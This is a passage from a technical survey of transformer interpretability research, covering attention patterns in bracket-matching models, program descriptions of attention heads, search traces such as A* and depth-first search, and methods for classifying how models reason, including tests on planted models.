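To see why, suppose the still-open bracket adds (1, 0) to the output if it is square and (−1, 0) if it is round, and that every matched pair adds a net (0, 0.1). After 1,000 matched pairs, the totals are (1, 100) and (−1, 100). The next step rescales each vector to length 1, giving about (0.01, 1) and (−0.01, 1). The two bracket types now give nearly the same vector, and with enough pairs the difference becomes too small for the later parts of the model to use. To avoid this at every length, matched pairs must add a net zero.

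The condition restricts the product of attention and content, but the attention itself can vary widely. If a head attends twice as strongly to closing brackets as to opening ones, the two still cancel when the vector it reads from opening brackets is twice as long. Even uniform attention can work, with the first layer subtracting the number of closing brackets from the number of opening ones to find the depth, and the second letting matched pairs cancel. Models that the researchers trained with attention fixed to be uniform reached more than 99% accuracy. As in the Tracr program that averages over all earlier tokens, the attention pattern contains no information about the method.

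The theorem assumes that the first layer passes on only each bracket's type and depth, that every bracket contributes something, and that the normalisation rescales even very small vectors. The proof that balance is sufficient also uses a specially constructed six-layer MLP. For models that are only nearly optimal on strings of limited length, a second theorem requires the leftover from a matched pair to be small, with a bound that shrinks in proportion to the length.

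Larger transformers can contain the same solutions, since extra layers can pass their input on unchanged. This shows that uninformative attention patterns are possible, but not that training will produce them. To test this, the researchers trained two-layer, one-head models from 40 random starting points and measured the squared difference between their attention patterns on a string of 16 brackets. The difference averaged 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for randomly generated patterns. All the models were at least 97% accurate on strings like those in training.

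Two of the paper's other results make this less damaging for attention-based classifiers. When the researchers imposed the restricted first layer that the theorem assumes, the average difference fell to 0.24, so a constrained architecture can produce fairly consistent patterns. The ordinary models did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, which suggests that they had not learned the full algorithm. Some may have had different attention patterns because they used different imperfect strategies, which a classifier should separate.

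The paper also found attention patterns that look meaningful but are unrelated to the task. In transformers trained to copy bracket strings, which requires only the current token, some heads attended mainly to closing brackets. In one four-layer model that was more than 96% accurate, none of the readable patterns was related to copying. The residual stream can carry each token to the output without attention.

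It may still be possible to understand a particular model by examining its attention, MLPs and residual stream together. Attention alone can also be useful when it correlates with a strategy. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) trained many models on bracket strings that two rules explained equally well. One rule checks that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones, and the other checks that the brackets nest properly. A string such as ")(" satisfies only the first rule.

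Attention patterns on ordinary strings predicted which rule a model would follow on new strings, even when the model's implementation of the rule did not rely on those patterns. A classifier can therefore use them to predict behaviour in similar models. Using them for other models is risky, because a pattern that only accompanies a strategy could stop doing so if the architecture or training changes.

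### Describing heads with short programs

A reference map lists the tokens that a task needs. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, instead looked for a short Python program that reproduces each head's attention. They gave a language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, a summary of the head's strongest attention weights on a few children's stories. The language model wrote a function that takes a sentence and returns an attention pattern, then revised the function once after seeing where it had done best and worst. The method produced 1,664 programs, one for every head in four language models, for about $150.

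The researchers scored each program by its overlap with the real pattern:

IoU = Σ min(A, Â) / Σ max(A, Â)

A is the head's pattern and Â is the program's. If a head gives two tokens weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the program gives them 1 and 0, the overlap is 0.7/1.3, or 0.54.

On held-out stories, the best program for each head had an average overlap of 69% in GPT-2 small, 74% in TinyLlama-1.1B and 79% in Llama-3B. An appendix gives lower averages of 61% for GPT-2 small and 67% for TinyLlama-1.1B. BERT, which can attend in both directions, was harder to describe.

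The best program for a head was originally written for a different head in 95.8% of cases in GPT-2 and 99.9% in TinyLlama. Programs averaged only 46% and 28%, respectively, on the heads they were written for. Much of the success therefore came from searching a large library, and it may reflect how many heads have simple, similar patterns more than how well a language model can explain a given head.

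Hayes and colleagues also replaced heads' attention patterns with the programs' outputs, starting with the best matches. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by an average of as little as 16%. When they used programs from the wrong category as a control, perplexity rose by more than 1,000% within the first 5% to 10% of heads replaced. The control is imperfect because the categories failed the researchers' own test of whether their attention patterns were distinct.

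Comparing the programs with simply deleting the heads is a more demanding test. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, the programs raised perplexity less than deletion did at every level tested. In TinyLlama, there was no difference until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or deleted. On question-answering tests, programs and deletion had nearly the same effect until about half of GPT-2's heads and a third of TinyLlama's had been replaced. Hayes and colleagues think that many of the best-matched heads are attention sinks, which attend mostly to the first token and contribute little. A program can describe such a head accurately without explaining anything that the model's performance depends on.

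The programs also describe only where a head attends. The replaced heads kept their own weights for what to read and write, so a program such as "attend to odd permutations" could describe the parity heads in Li and colleagues' models without showing how the models use parity.

All the heads in this study came from natural models, so researchers could judge each program only by overlap and replacement. Tracr models would allow a stricter test, because researchers could compare each program with the `select` instruction behind the head, including on inputs other than the stories or strings used to find the program.

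## Search traces: models trained to write out a known algorithm

Researchers can also train a model to write out the steps of a known algorithm before its answer. Search algorithms are convenient for this because programs can generate any number of example traces and check the traces the model writes. As with models trained on worked sums, the researchers know which procedure the text follows, but not how the network produces the text or whether the answer depends on it.

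### Three searches of one maze

In this small maze, # is a wall, and the task is to get from S to G:

```
A # # #
B S C G
```

Breadth-first search, depth-first search and A* all find the route S, C, G, but they examine the cells in different orders. Suppose each considers B before C when it has no other reason to choose:

| Algorithm | Which cell it examines next | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first | The one that has been waiting longest | S, B, C, A, G |
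| Depth-first | An unvisited neighbour of the current cell, or the previous cell if there is none | S, B, A, B, S, C, G |
| A* | The one with the lowest estimated total distance | S, C, G |

A* adds *g*, the number of steps from the start, to *h*, an estimate of the distance left. In mazes, the estimate is usually the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. B is one step from S and three from G, so its total is 4. The total for C is 1 + 1 = 2, so A* examines C next and never examines B.

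A search that used only *h* would also visit S, C and G in that order. So one trace can fit several algorithms, and testing a classifier requires mazes where the candidate algorithms produce different traces.

### The tokens of a Searchformer trace

Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A\**, trained transformers on A* traces for mazes and for Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto docks. In these traces, "create" adds a cell to the waiting list and "close" marks it as examined. The numbers that follow are the cell's coordinates, its distance from the start and its estimated distance to the goal. If B is at (0, 0), the trace for the maze above is:

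```
create 1 0 c0 c2
close  1 0 c0 c2
create 0 0 c1 c3
create 2 0 c1 c1
close  2 0 c1 c1
create 3 0 c2 c0
close  3 0 c2 c0
plan   1 0
plan   2 0
plan   3 0
```

The "plan" lines are the answer. Some of the models learned from a version of A* that always broke ties the same way, so each maze had only one correct trace. On more than 90% of new mazes, these models wrote the whole trace and answer, often thousands of tokens, without a mistake. Others learned from a version that broke ties at random, so a classifier for those models has to accept many different traces as A*.

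Searchformer is the name for the models produced by a later stage of training. For each Sokoban training puzzle, the researchers sampled 32 traces from a trained model and kept the shortest one that ended in an optimal answer, if it was shorter than the original. They then trained the model on these shorter traces and repeated the process twice. The final model solved 93.7% of test puzzles optimally, up from 90.8%, and its traces were on average 26.8% shorter than A*'s.

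Lehnert and colleagues say that this model no longer imitates A*. But it still writes "create" and "close", so a classifier that recognises A* by its vocabulary would mislabel the model as using A*. The label from its original training no longer applies either, and nobody has identified the search procedure that replaced A*.

### Valid traces and correct answers

For *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues wrote a program that replays a model's trace and checks each step against the maze. No program can reliably check reasoning in ordinary language this way. Theirs rejects a trace that enters a wall, creates a cell that isn't next to the last closed one, or closes a cell that isn't on the waiting list. It also rejects a trace if the model's answer differs from the route found in the trace.

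The errors it lists don't include closing the wrong cell from the waiting list, and the researchers say they did not check whether traces were optimal. If these are the only checks, a breadth-first trace written with the same tokens would pass. In the small maze, closing B before C would break none of the listed rules. So a valid trace in this study is a legitimate search of the right maze, but not necessarily an A* search.

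The researchers trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch, each on 500,000 mazes of 30 by 30 cells with correct A* traces. One model was trained on mazes without loops and another on mazes with randomly placed walls. On new mazes of the same type, the loop-free model answered 79.9% correctly, and 97.7% of those correct answers had valid traces. The random-wall model answered 56.2% correctly, and 81.1% of those correct answers had valid traces.

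Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that a trace's validity doesn't reliably predict whether the answer is correct, because some correct answers have invalid traces. Requiring every correct answer to have a valid trace is a strict standard, and the loop-free model comes close to meeting it. The link between validity and correctness was weaker on harder problems. In another experiment, they trained a model on mazes whose A* traces had 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. On new mazes in that range, 87.9% of its correct answers had valid traces. When A* needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, only 51.8% did, and the share of all its answers that were correct fell from 67.8% to 16.2%.

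Trace length is similarly limited as a signature of A*. The rank correlation between the lengths of the loop-free model's traces and A*'s was 0.98 on loop-free mazes but 0.02 on random-wall mazes. A classifier that relied on trace length would therefore work only on mazes like those in training.

Some responses contained a legitimate search but gave a different route as the answer. Across five types of test maze, this happened in 8.2% of the loop-free model's responses and 6.7% of the random-wall model's. These cases are the most direct evidence that an answer can differ from its trace, although some may be copying errors.

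The researchers also repeated the random-wall training with different starting weights. On the model's own type of maze, the new table lists 58.9% validity and 64.9% accuracy. The two columns are so close on every type of maze that the validity column probably counts valid traces among all responses. If so, about 91% of correct answers had valid traces, compared with 81% in the first run. The link between valid traces and correct answers may therefore vary in strength between models with the same training data.

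Further training can also weaken the link between traces and answers. Valmeekam and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make correct answers more likely. The random-wall model's accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct answers with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In the loop-free model, validity stayed at about 98% as accuracy rose to 89.6%. Training on answers therefore doesn't always weaken the link, but a model that has had such training can't be labeled from its original A* training alone.

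### Training on another maze's trace

In their most surprising experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled the traces between training mazes. Each example still had the right maze and the right answer, but the trace between them described a search of a different maze. The models learned to write these mismatched traces, and none of their traces was valid for the maze they were solving. Their answers were often better than those of the models trained on correct traces:

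| Training mazes | Test mazes | Accuracy after correct traces | Accuracy after mismatched traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free | Loop-free, same type | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Loop-free | Loop-free, long corridors | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Loop-free | Caves | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Loop-free | 40.8% | 45.8% |
| Random walls | Random walls, same type | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Random walls | Caves | 62.1% | 95.4% |

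A model trained on loop-free mazes without traces reached only 10.0% on the same type of maze. The advantage of mismatched traces on random-wall mazes also persisted with new starting weights and with a new shuffle.

So a trace can help even when it describes the wrong maze. One explanation is that the network stores intermediate results in the extra tokens, using a code unrelated to what the words mean to a reader. *State over Tokens* (2025) proposes treating reasoning tokens this way, as storage for a computation's state. The maze experiment doesn't test that idea directly, and the traces might instead help by changing what the model learns during training.

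Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the consistency of the traces matters more than their meaning. In a smaller experiment with 50,000 mazes, shuffling a quarter, half or three quarters of the traces gave accuracies of 64.7%, 61.8% and 60.0%. When all the traces were shuffled, accuracy returned to at least the level reached with correct traces.

The experiment shows that a model can learn to solve these mazes without a valid trace, but not that the models trained on correct traces don't use theirs, because those are different models. The models trained on correct traces may do worse because they depend on their traces. Keeping an accurate record of a search is hard, and about 36% of the loop-free model's traces contained a formatting error, compared with 10% for the model trained on mismatched traces. If such errors cause wrong answers, the model trained on mismatched traces has an advantage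 because its traces are easier to write.

The results for a pretrained language model also point in a different direction. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 loop-free mazes, with the search written in sentences. These are its accuracies:

| Test mazes | Answers only | Correct traces | Mismatched traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free, same type | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Loop-free, short dead ends | 98.5% | 99.9% | 98.2% |
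| Loop-free, long corridors | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |
| Caves | 61.5% | 53.4% | 38.1% |
| Random walls | 0.2% | 6.0% | 0.7% |

Valmeekam and colleagues describe these results as largely consistent with the others. However, training on correct traces worked better than training on mismatched ones for every type of maze. Training on mismatched traces worked better than training on answers alone for only one type, random walls, where hardly any answers were right. The content of the traces therefore seems to have mattered for this model, at least on mazes with long corridors. The same group also reports that pretrained models fine-tuned for question answering gave results similar to the original ones.

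Models trained on mismatched traces are useful for testing classifiers because each trace looks like a correct A* search but can't be how the model found its route. A classifier that reads the trace without the maze would probably label it A*.

### Finding a path without writing a trace

A transformer can also search within its layers, without writing anything down. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) gave small transformers a list of one-way connections between numbered points, along with a start and a goal, and asked for the next point on a path to the goal. The researchers had not built an algorithm into the models, so they tried to reconstruct the one the models had learned.

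In a proposed algorithm called path merging, the activations for each point store the set of points it leads to. In the chain 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5, the first layer extends the set for each point to the next point. The second layer merges the set for 2 into the set for 1, which then extends to 3. The same layer extends the set for 3 to 5, so the third layer can merge that set into the set for 1, which then also extends to 5. The distance each set covers can double with each layer, as in the associative algorithm for tracking shuffles.

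The researchers reconstructed the computation separately for each input:

1. They set each attention weight to zero, or raised it to the highest value in its row. They kept the weights whose change clearly lowered the score of the model's answer, or altered an important weight in the last layer.
2. For each weight they kept, they changed the input one point or position at a time and recalculated the match between the two tokens involved. This form of activation patching showed which parts of the input that use of attention depended on.
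3. Working up from the first layer, they connected the operations whose inputs they could account for, and dropped those that didn't lead to the answer.

An input counted as explained if an unbroken chain of merges carried every point on the path to the final answer. The researchers tested 2,000 inputs and report that path merging explained almost all examples in the trained models. The same method did not find path merging in an untrained network, so it doesn't find merges in every network.

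The method's success shows that the models merged paths, but it doesn't rule out other algorithms or heuristics running alongside, as Saparov and colleagues acknowledge. The method discards attention operations that are neither merges nor copies from points connected to the start or goal. The merges were also inefficient, often combining smaller sets than the ones available. The researchers use this inefficiency to explain why a model trained on searches of up to 12 steps could manage 13 and 14 but no more.

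At some layers, a token attended strongly to every token except one, and the information came from that exception. A classifier that relies only on large attention weights would miss this.

### What depth-first traces leave unknown

Saparov and colleagues also trained models on depth-first traces. Each model received the graph and the points visited so far, and had to predict the next point. Three layers were enough to learn this for every graph size tested, whereas the chance of an eight-layer model learning to search without a trace fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. Larger graphs were still harder for the depth-first models, and making the models bigger didn't help once the extra computation was taken into account.

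The researchers knew the rule behind the depth-first models' traces but did not reconstruct the algorithm inside those models. They had good evidence about the mechanism in the models without traces, but no text to give a trace-based classifier.

The format of a trace also affects what a network has to compute. In *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) found that transformers learned breadth-first traversal of trees reliably but had trouble with depth-first traversal. A breadth-first trace contains the queue of nodes to visit, so the next node is easy to find. Before backtracking in a depth-first search, the model has to check that it has visited every child of the current node, and the evidence may be scattered through the trace.

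If the model finds each child's record with probability *r*, it finds all *k* records with probability *r*^*k*, which is about 72% when *r* is 0.99 and there are 32 children. Measured accuracy followed this formula fairly closely, with some deviation at 128 children. When the researchers rewrote the traces to list the visited children at each step, models learned depth-first traversal as well as breadth-first. Both formats used the same algorithm but required the model to attend to different positions, so an attention-based classifier trained on one format could fail on the other.

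Phua and colleagues found another problem in models trained on the traces of a backtracking solver. In one task, the solver had to find true-or-false values that satisfy a set of conditions. Whether to backtrack should depend only on the current values and any contradiction they have produced, but the models could make different decisions in the same state if they had reached it by different routes. Blocking attention to earlier steps made the decisions identical.

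A model can therefore write a reasonable backtracking trace while using a rule that isn't in the solver. One trace won't reveal this, so a classifier would have to compare the model's decisions after different histories that lead to the same state.

### Writing the weights for a search

Researchers can know both the trace and the mechanism by writing the weights themselves. Ma and Sojoudi (2026) did this in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* for a two-layer transformer that performs depth-first search. The first layer copies information from each token to the next, so each step in the trace also includes information from the previous step. The second layer has a forward head and a backtracking head.

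The forward head gives a high score to the current cell's neighbours and cancels it for any that are already in the trace. The backtracking head gives a lower score to the cell from which the search first entered the current one. If the two scores are 2 and 1, and we ignore small copying errors, the model searches the maze above like this:

| Trace so far | Forward head | Backtracking head | Next cell |
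|---|---|---|---|
| S | B: 2, C: 2 | – | B or C |
| S, B | A: 2 | S: 1 | A |
| S, B, A | – | B: 1 | B |
| S, B, A, B | – | S: 1 | S |
| S, B, A, B, S | C: 2 | – | C |
| S, B, A, B, S, C | G: 2 | S: 1 | G |

Ma and Sojoudi also proved that training can produce this mechanism, but they fixed the first layer and what the second layer's heads read and write, and trained only where those heads attend. In an experiment on graphs with 16 points, the model eventually chose a correct next step in all 64,325 test states.

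They also constructed a deeper version that looks ahead. With *k* ≥ 3 layers, it first checks whether any unvisited neighbour is within 2^(*k*−3) steps of the goal. If one is, it goes there; otherwise it continues with ordinary depth-first search. The three-layer version can look one step beyond each neighbour, so it would detect that C is next to G and write S, C, G, which is the order in which A* examines the cells.

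The two-layer model could also write S, C, G, since B and C have equal scores at the start. The same trace can therefore come from two exactly known mechanisms. The two-layer model would choose C by chance, while the other model computes that C is next to the goal.

*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a different mechanism for depth-first search. The model explores a hidden tree, and at each step it goes either up to the parent node or down to one of the children. One attention head finds the children the model has already tried and lowers their scores. The other raises the score for going up if the current node is a dead end and lowers it otherwise. Once the model has tried every child, going up has the highest score.

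Yang and colleagues also trained a model of this design with a reward for reaching the goal, without showing it any example traces. It learned weights close to the constructed ones, and after training on trees one and two levels deep, it could search deeper ones. They note that other constructions are possible, and Ma and Sojoudi's model is an example. On a tree, both models can visit the nodes in the same order, but one writes the name of the next node and the other writes a direction, so researchers would have to adapt at least one of them to get identical traces.

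Constructing weights for an algorithm doesn't show what a transformer will learn from traces of it. In *Transformers in the Dark*, Kim, Zeng and colleagues (2026) constructed weights for six methods of exploring a tree, such as always following the most promising branch. They also trained ordinary transformers on traces from the same six methods. The trained transformers matched the original methods on six measures of performance, including how often they found the best reward.

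Kim and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the original algorithms and the transformers gave to each possible next step. These were similar for the two methods that choose directly among all unvisited nodes, but differed much more for the four that work down from the root. The researchers think this is partly because the training traces left out the path from the root, which their constructed models write down. Overall performance would be a poor basis for labeling these models, because a transformer can match the original algorithm's performance while making different decisions.

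### Testing both kinds of classifier on the same models

Ma and Sojoudi's two depth-first models could test trace-based and attention-based classifiers together. Each model would need two labels, one for the search its trace describes and one for the mechanism that produced it. The experimenter would choose some mazes on which the models leave identical traces and others on which their traces differ:

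| Mazes | Trace-based classifier | Attention-based classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Identical traces | Can't separate the models | Should separate them |
| Different traces | Should separate them | Should separate them |
| Identical traces, with the tokens renamed | Should give the same labels as before | Should give the same labels as before |

A trace-based classifier that separated the models in the first row would have to be using something other than the trace. An attention-based classifier that failed to separate them might be recognising only the text the model was writing. The third row tests whether either classifier depends on words such as "create" and "close".

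As with Tracr models, a classifier could identify the algorithm from the number of layers, so the experimenter should add idle layers to the smaller model. Strict IIT could then produce versions with more natural weights. Models trained on mismatched traces would also be useful for testing the trace-based classifier, although nobody knows how they produce their answers.

### What a correct A* label establishes

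A classifier that correctly labels a trace as A* has identified the order in which the text examines the cells. To do this properly, it has to check the trace against the maze and rule out other searches that would produce the same trace. Even a correct label does not show that the model used A* to find its answer, because the model might have found the route in its layers, as the path-merging models do, and then written a trace in the style it had learned.

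Editing the trace would help distinguish these possibilities. In the example trace, the experimenter could change B's estimated distance from 3 to 0, which lowers its total from 4 to 1. A model that chooses the next cell by comparing the totals in its trace should then close B, while a model that works out the order from the maze should still close C.

The experimenter could use a maze with two equally short routes and replace the model's trace with a valid one that leads to the other route. If the model's answer switches to that route, the model is reading its answer from the trace.

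Passing both tests would be good evidence that a model runs A* through its trace. The tests would not show how the network finds the lowest total at each step, because it could compare the waiting cells in pairs or all at once and write the same trace.

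## What tests on planted models miss about natural models

Several methods for classifying language models' reasoning are already in use. Their developers checked them against human labels, against other methods or by intervening on the model, but none of these checks used a model with a known strategy.

### Which sentences in a trace matter

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) label the sentences in a trace that have an outsized effect on what follows. They studied a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, using one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem. The traces averaged 144 sentences.

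Their main method is resampling. They generate 100 continuations that keep a sentence S and 100 that start just before it. From the second set, they keep only those where the new sentence differs in meaning from S. They then compare the final answers:

importance of S = KL( answers with a different sentence ‖ answers with S )

The KL divergence is 0 if S makes no difference to the answers.

One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each of the five base-16 digits corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first worked toward an answer of 20. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits, so the answer is 19. Continuations became less accurate from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then much more accurate at sentence 13, where the model starts converting the number to decimal. An older method, which interrupts the model and makes it answer at once,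 did not detect the role of sentence 13 because the model had not yet done the conversion.

Two more methods use attention. One looks for "receiver heads", which concentrate the attention of later sentences on a few earlier ones. The other blocks all attention to a sentence and measures how much the model's later predictions change.

When the researchers compared these methods with resampling, the rank correlations averaged 0.22 for receiver heads and 0.20 for blocking attention (0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart). This agreement is weak, and the comparison does not show which method is right when two disagree. The 16 strongest receiver heads mostly favoured the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60, but randomly chosen heads already had a correlation of 0.45. The researchers acknowledge that a sentence's position in the trace also affects these scores. Disabling receiver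 heads provides better evidence, because it reduced accuracy more than disabling random heads did.

The choice of method changes which sentences appear to matter most. GPT-4o labelled each sentence by its function, such as planning or calculating. When the researchers used resampling, sentences that planned or expressed doubt mattered most. When they forced an immediate answer, calculations mattered most. They give good reasons for preferring resampling, but a model with planted dependencies between its sentences would allow a direct test of both methods.

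### What each sentence does

*Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) labels every sentence in a trace. The labels come from Alan Schoenfeld's work in the 1980s, which used recordings of students and mathematicians thinking aloud. Schoenfeld divided problem solving into episodes of reading, analysing, planning, implementing, exploring, verifying and monitoring. The paper adds an eighth label for giving the answer.

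GPT-5 applied these labels to 410,991 sentences that 15 models had written about 100 olympiad-level problems. As a check, people labelled 7,067 sentences from nine of the problems, and GPT-5 agreed with them on 86.3%, with a kappa of 0.83. This kappa is far higher than the 0.37 between the two experts in *Learning How to Cube*, and it is good evidence that GPT-5 applies the labels as people do.

The labels still describe only the text, which may not show how the model found its answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that one model solves 82% of problems like those in its training data, even though every trace it writes is for a different problem.

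Another problem is that the researchers could see only the final response from some commercial models. They counted 0.7% of o1-mini's response as exploration, compared with 9% to 14% for the models with visible traces. The hidden reasoning may well contain much more exploration.

The labels are also broader than strategies. A model that adds 3, 5, 2 and 6 with a running total is labeled "implementing", and so is one that adds them in pairs. This breadth matters less for predicting errors. In 500 traces, moving from exploring to monitoring was associated with correct answers, and spending a large share of the trace exploring was associated with wrong ones. Such associations can be useful even if the text doesn't describe the model's computation.

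### The shuffled-trace control

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested whether a model's attention to its trace depends on the trace's content. They measured attention on the original trace and again after shuffling its sentences. They labelled the attention "semantic" if the two measurements differed by at least 7 percentage points, and "positional" otherwise.

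They set the cut-off at 7 because the same data had a break there, and those data covered only three models on five tasks, with 50 examples each. The gaps were 3 to 19 points for DeepSeek-R1, 5 to 15 for Qwen3-8B and 0 to 6 for the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The gaps for new models could easily fall on both sides of the cut-off with no natural break between them.

The researchers also removed one sentence at a time and checked whether the answer changed. On grade-school mathematics, Qwen3-0.6B's answer changed 55% of the time, although its attention gap was zero. They conclude that the model uses its trace through position rather than content. But a model might also attend to the sentence it needs wherever that sentence appears. Shuffling would then move the model's attention without reducing it, and the control would mislabel the model "positional". Researchers could check this with a planted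 head that attends to a particular word anywhere in the trace.

The removal test can be ambiguous too. Basu and Chakraborty wrote short reviews in which a single cue decides whether the review is positive. Removing a sentence from the trace changed the answers of three models 3% to 18% of the time, but changed MiniMax-M2.5's answer every time. They conclude that MiniMax-M2.5 does genuine reasoning about even trivial reviews. On ordinary reviews, the same model was right at most 1% of the time when it had to answer without a trace. It may instead fail whenever its trace doesn't have the expected form. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the researchers knew what information the reviews contained, but not what the model did with it.

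Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) label a different attention pattern in *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* As the model writes its answer, its attention moves forward through the trace and keeps returning to a few key steps. Three people judged 200 solutions to grade-school problems and disagreed about 3. Of the rest, 159 correct and 3 incorrect solutions showed the pattern, while 12 correct and 23 incorrect ones did not. The pattern therefore predicts correctness well, but any answer that restates the trace in order would probably produce it, whichever algorithm the model had used.

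### Programs recovered from ordinary transformers

Some natural models are small enough to translate into a program. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers in the ordinary way and translated them into D-RASP, a version of RASP with softmax attention. The earlier neural decompiler had worked only on Tracr models.

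1. Simplify the layer normalisation. This operation rescales the activations at each position by their own spread, σ. The method replaces it with a fixed scale, γ′:

   (x − mean) · γ / √(σ² + ε) + β  →  (x − mean) · γ′ + β

2. Rewrite the transformer as a program, with a separate variable for every route that information can take through it. Each attention head becomes a set of `select` and `aggregate` instructions, and each MLP becomes a function applied at every position. If the first step changes nothing, the program computes exactly what the transformer computes.
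3. Remove the parts of the program that hardly affect the model's predictions.
4. Replace the remaining matrices and functions with simple operations from a library, such as "attend to the same token". Where none fits, people inspect the inputs and outputs.

In practice, the method combines the first three steps because the full program would be too long to write out. A translation counts as successful if the program makes the same predictions as the model on at least 90% of inputs.

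Pruning reduced the program for a four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string from 16,201,616 lines to three. The pruned program averages over all the tokens with uniform attention, uses the averages as scores, and picks the highest. Pruning the 56-line program for a one-layer model trained on the same task produced an equivalent program.

The program recovered from a sorting model is more surprising. Given 10, 15, 4, 9 and a separator, the model writes 4, 9, 10, 15 and an end marker. It picks the smallest number at the separator. After that, it attends most to numbers slightly larger than the one it has just written, so after 4 it attends mostly to 9. The MLP then selects one number from this mixture. After 15 there is no larger number, so the attention spreads out and the MLP outputs the end marker.

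Tracr's sorting program instead finds each number's position by counting the smaller numbers. It produces the whole sorted list at once, whereas this model writes one number at a time, so it makes sense that their methods differ. But a classifier that had learned to recognize sorting only from Tracr would find no counts or target positions in this model.

### Readable models and models that generalise

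Huang and colleagues trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested on inputs of up to 150. Their tasks included 11 algorithmic ones, such as sorting and copying, and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. For each task, they selected the model that did best on long inputs:

| Tasks | Generalised to long inputs | Of these, translated | Did not generalise | Of these, translated |
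|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Because of this selection, these figures don't measure how often ordinary training produces a readable model. A second experiment comes closer to measuring this. For each of the eight algorithmic tasks in the first column, the researchers trained ten models, changing only the random seed. They could translate 56 of the 80 models. The same number generalised, but the two groups were not identical. On one task, they translated two models although none of the ten generalised, and on another they could translate only seven although all ten generalised.

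Bakalova (2026), in a blog post also called *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, writes that models that don't generalise cannot be decompiled. Given these exceptions, that is slightly too strong, but decompilation clearly tends to fail on such models.

A model that fails on long inputs may behave erratically there, in ways no short program could reproduce. The researchers therefore took six models that were nearly perfect on short inputs and poor on long ones, and tried to match only their behaviour on short inputs. This worked for three. For the other three, simplifying the normalisation still eliminated nearly all agreement with the original model, even on short inputs.

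A failed translation doesn't prove that no short program exists. Five of the formal-language models were perfect on long inputs but depended on the exact normalisation. One of these handled brackets nested up to three deep. The method worked for depths of 2, 4 and 12, so depth 3 alone seems unlikely to require an unreadable algorithm.

Every compiled model has a short program because somebody wrote one, and the transformers in InterpBench and the permutation-detection testbed inherit theirs. Among ordinary models, short programs turned up mostly in those that generalise. Testbeds of clean algorithms therefore contain a larger share of readable models than the natural population does, and a classifier's score on them is probably closer to its score on the readable part of that population than to its score on the whole.

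Huang and colleagues recovered no program from their models for three ordinary tasks: binary addition, copying strings with repeated tokens, and judging whether the number of ones is even. The model for the last task was 93.9% accurate at the training lengths, so it had learned something a user might want to classify. Adding models like this to a testbed would show whether a classifier assigns them a familiar label that may not fit.

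The translated models could also be useful test cases. Seven models with the same architecture, all trained to copy strings in which no pair of neighbouring tokens repeats, yielded four different programs. These programs are different strategies for the same task, and nobody planted them. Conversely, ten models that find the most frequent character had seven different pruned circuits but only one program, so a classifier that compared circuits could split one strategy into seven. Labels based on these programs would be less certain than planted labels, because a program can disagree with its model on up to 10% of inputs.

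### Which algorithm predicts a hidden Markov sequence

In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the algorithm in much larger natural models. Their task uses sequences from hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states. Each state produces visible symbols with its own probabilities. The language model sees only the symbols and has to predict the next one.

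The researchers compared the models' predictions with those of several known methods:

| Method | How it predicts the next symbol |
|---|---|
| Bigram | Uses only the last symbol |
| n-gram | Learns weights for the last *n* symbols |
| Spectral | Uses counts of symbols, pairs and triples to update a belief about the hidden state |
| Baum–Welch | Repeatedly re-estimates the probabilities of the whole process |
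| Oracle | Knows the true probabilities and calculates the best prediction |

The researchers tested 12 pretrained models with up to 8 billion parameters on 75 processes. With enough context, the models usually came close to the oracle. No other method matched them on every process and at every length. The researchers ruled out Baum–Welch because it needed much shorter sequences than the language models to do well, which left the n-gram and spectral methods.

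A small transformer trained on a single process was interpretable. It needed one layer with one attention head, which attended mainly to recent symbols. Its output weights almost exactly matched the best linear predictor based on the last eight symbols.

For the pretrained models, they had to look for each candidate's intermediate quantities. In Qwen-3-1.7B, they reduced the activations at each layer to a few main directions and trained linear probes on the reduced activations. They then took 1,024 pairs of sequences on which a candidate's quantity differed and patched information from one run into the other, replacing either the whole activation at one position, only its main directions, or just enough to change the probe's output. A patch succeeded if the model's top prediction became the one implied by the candidate's new value.

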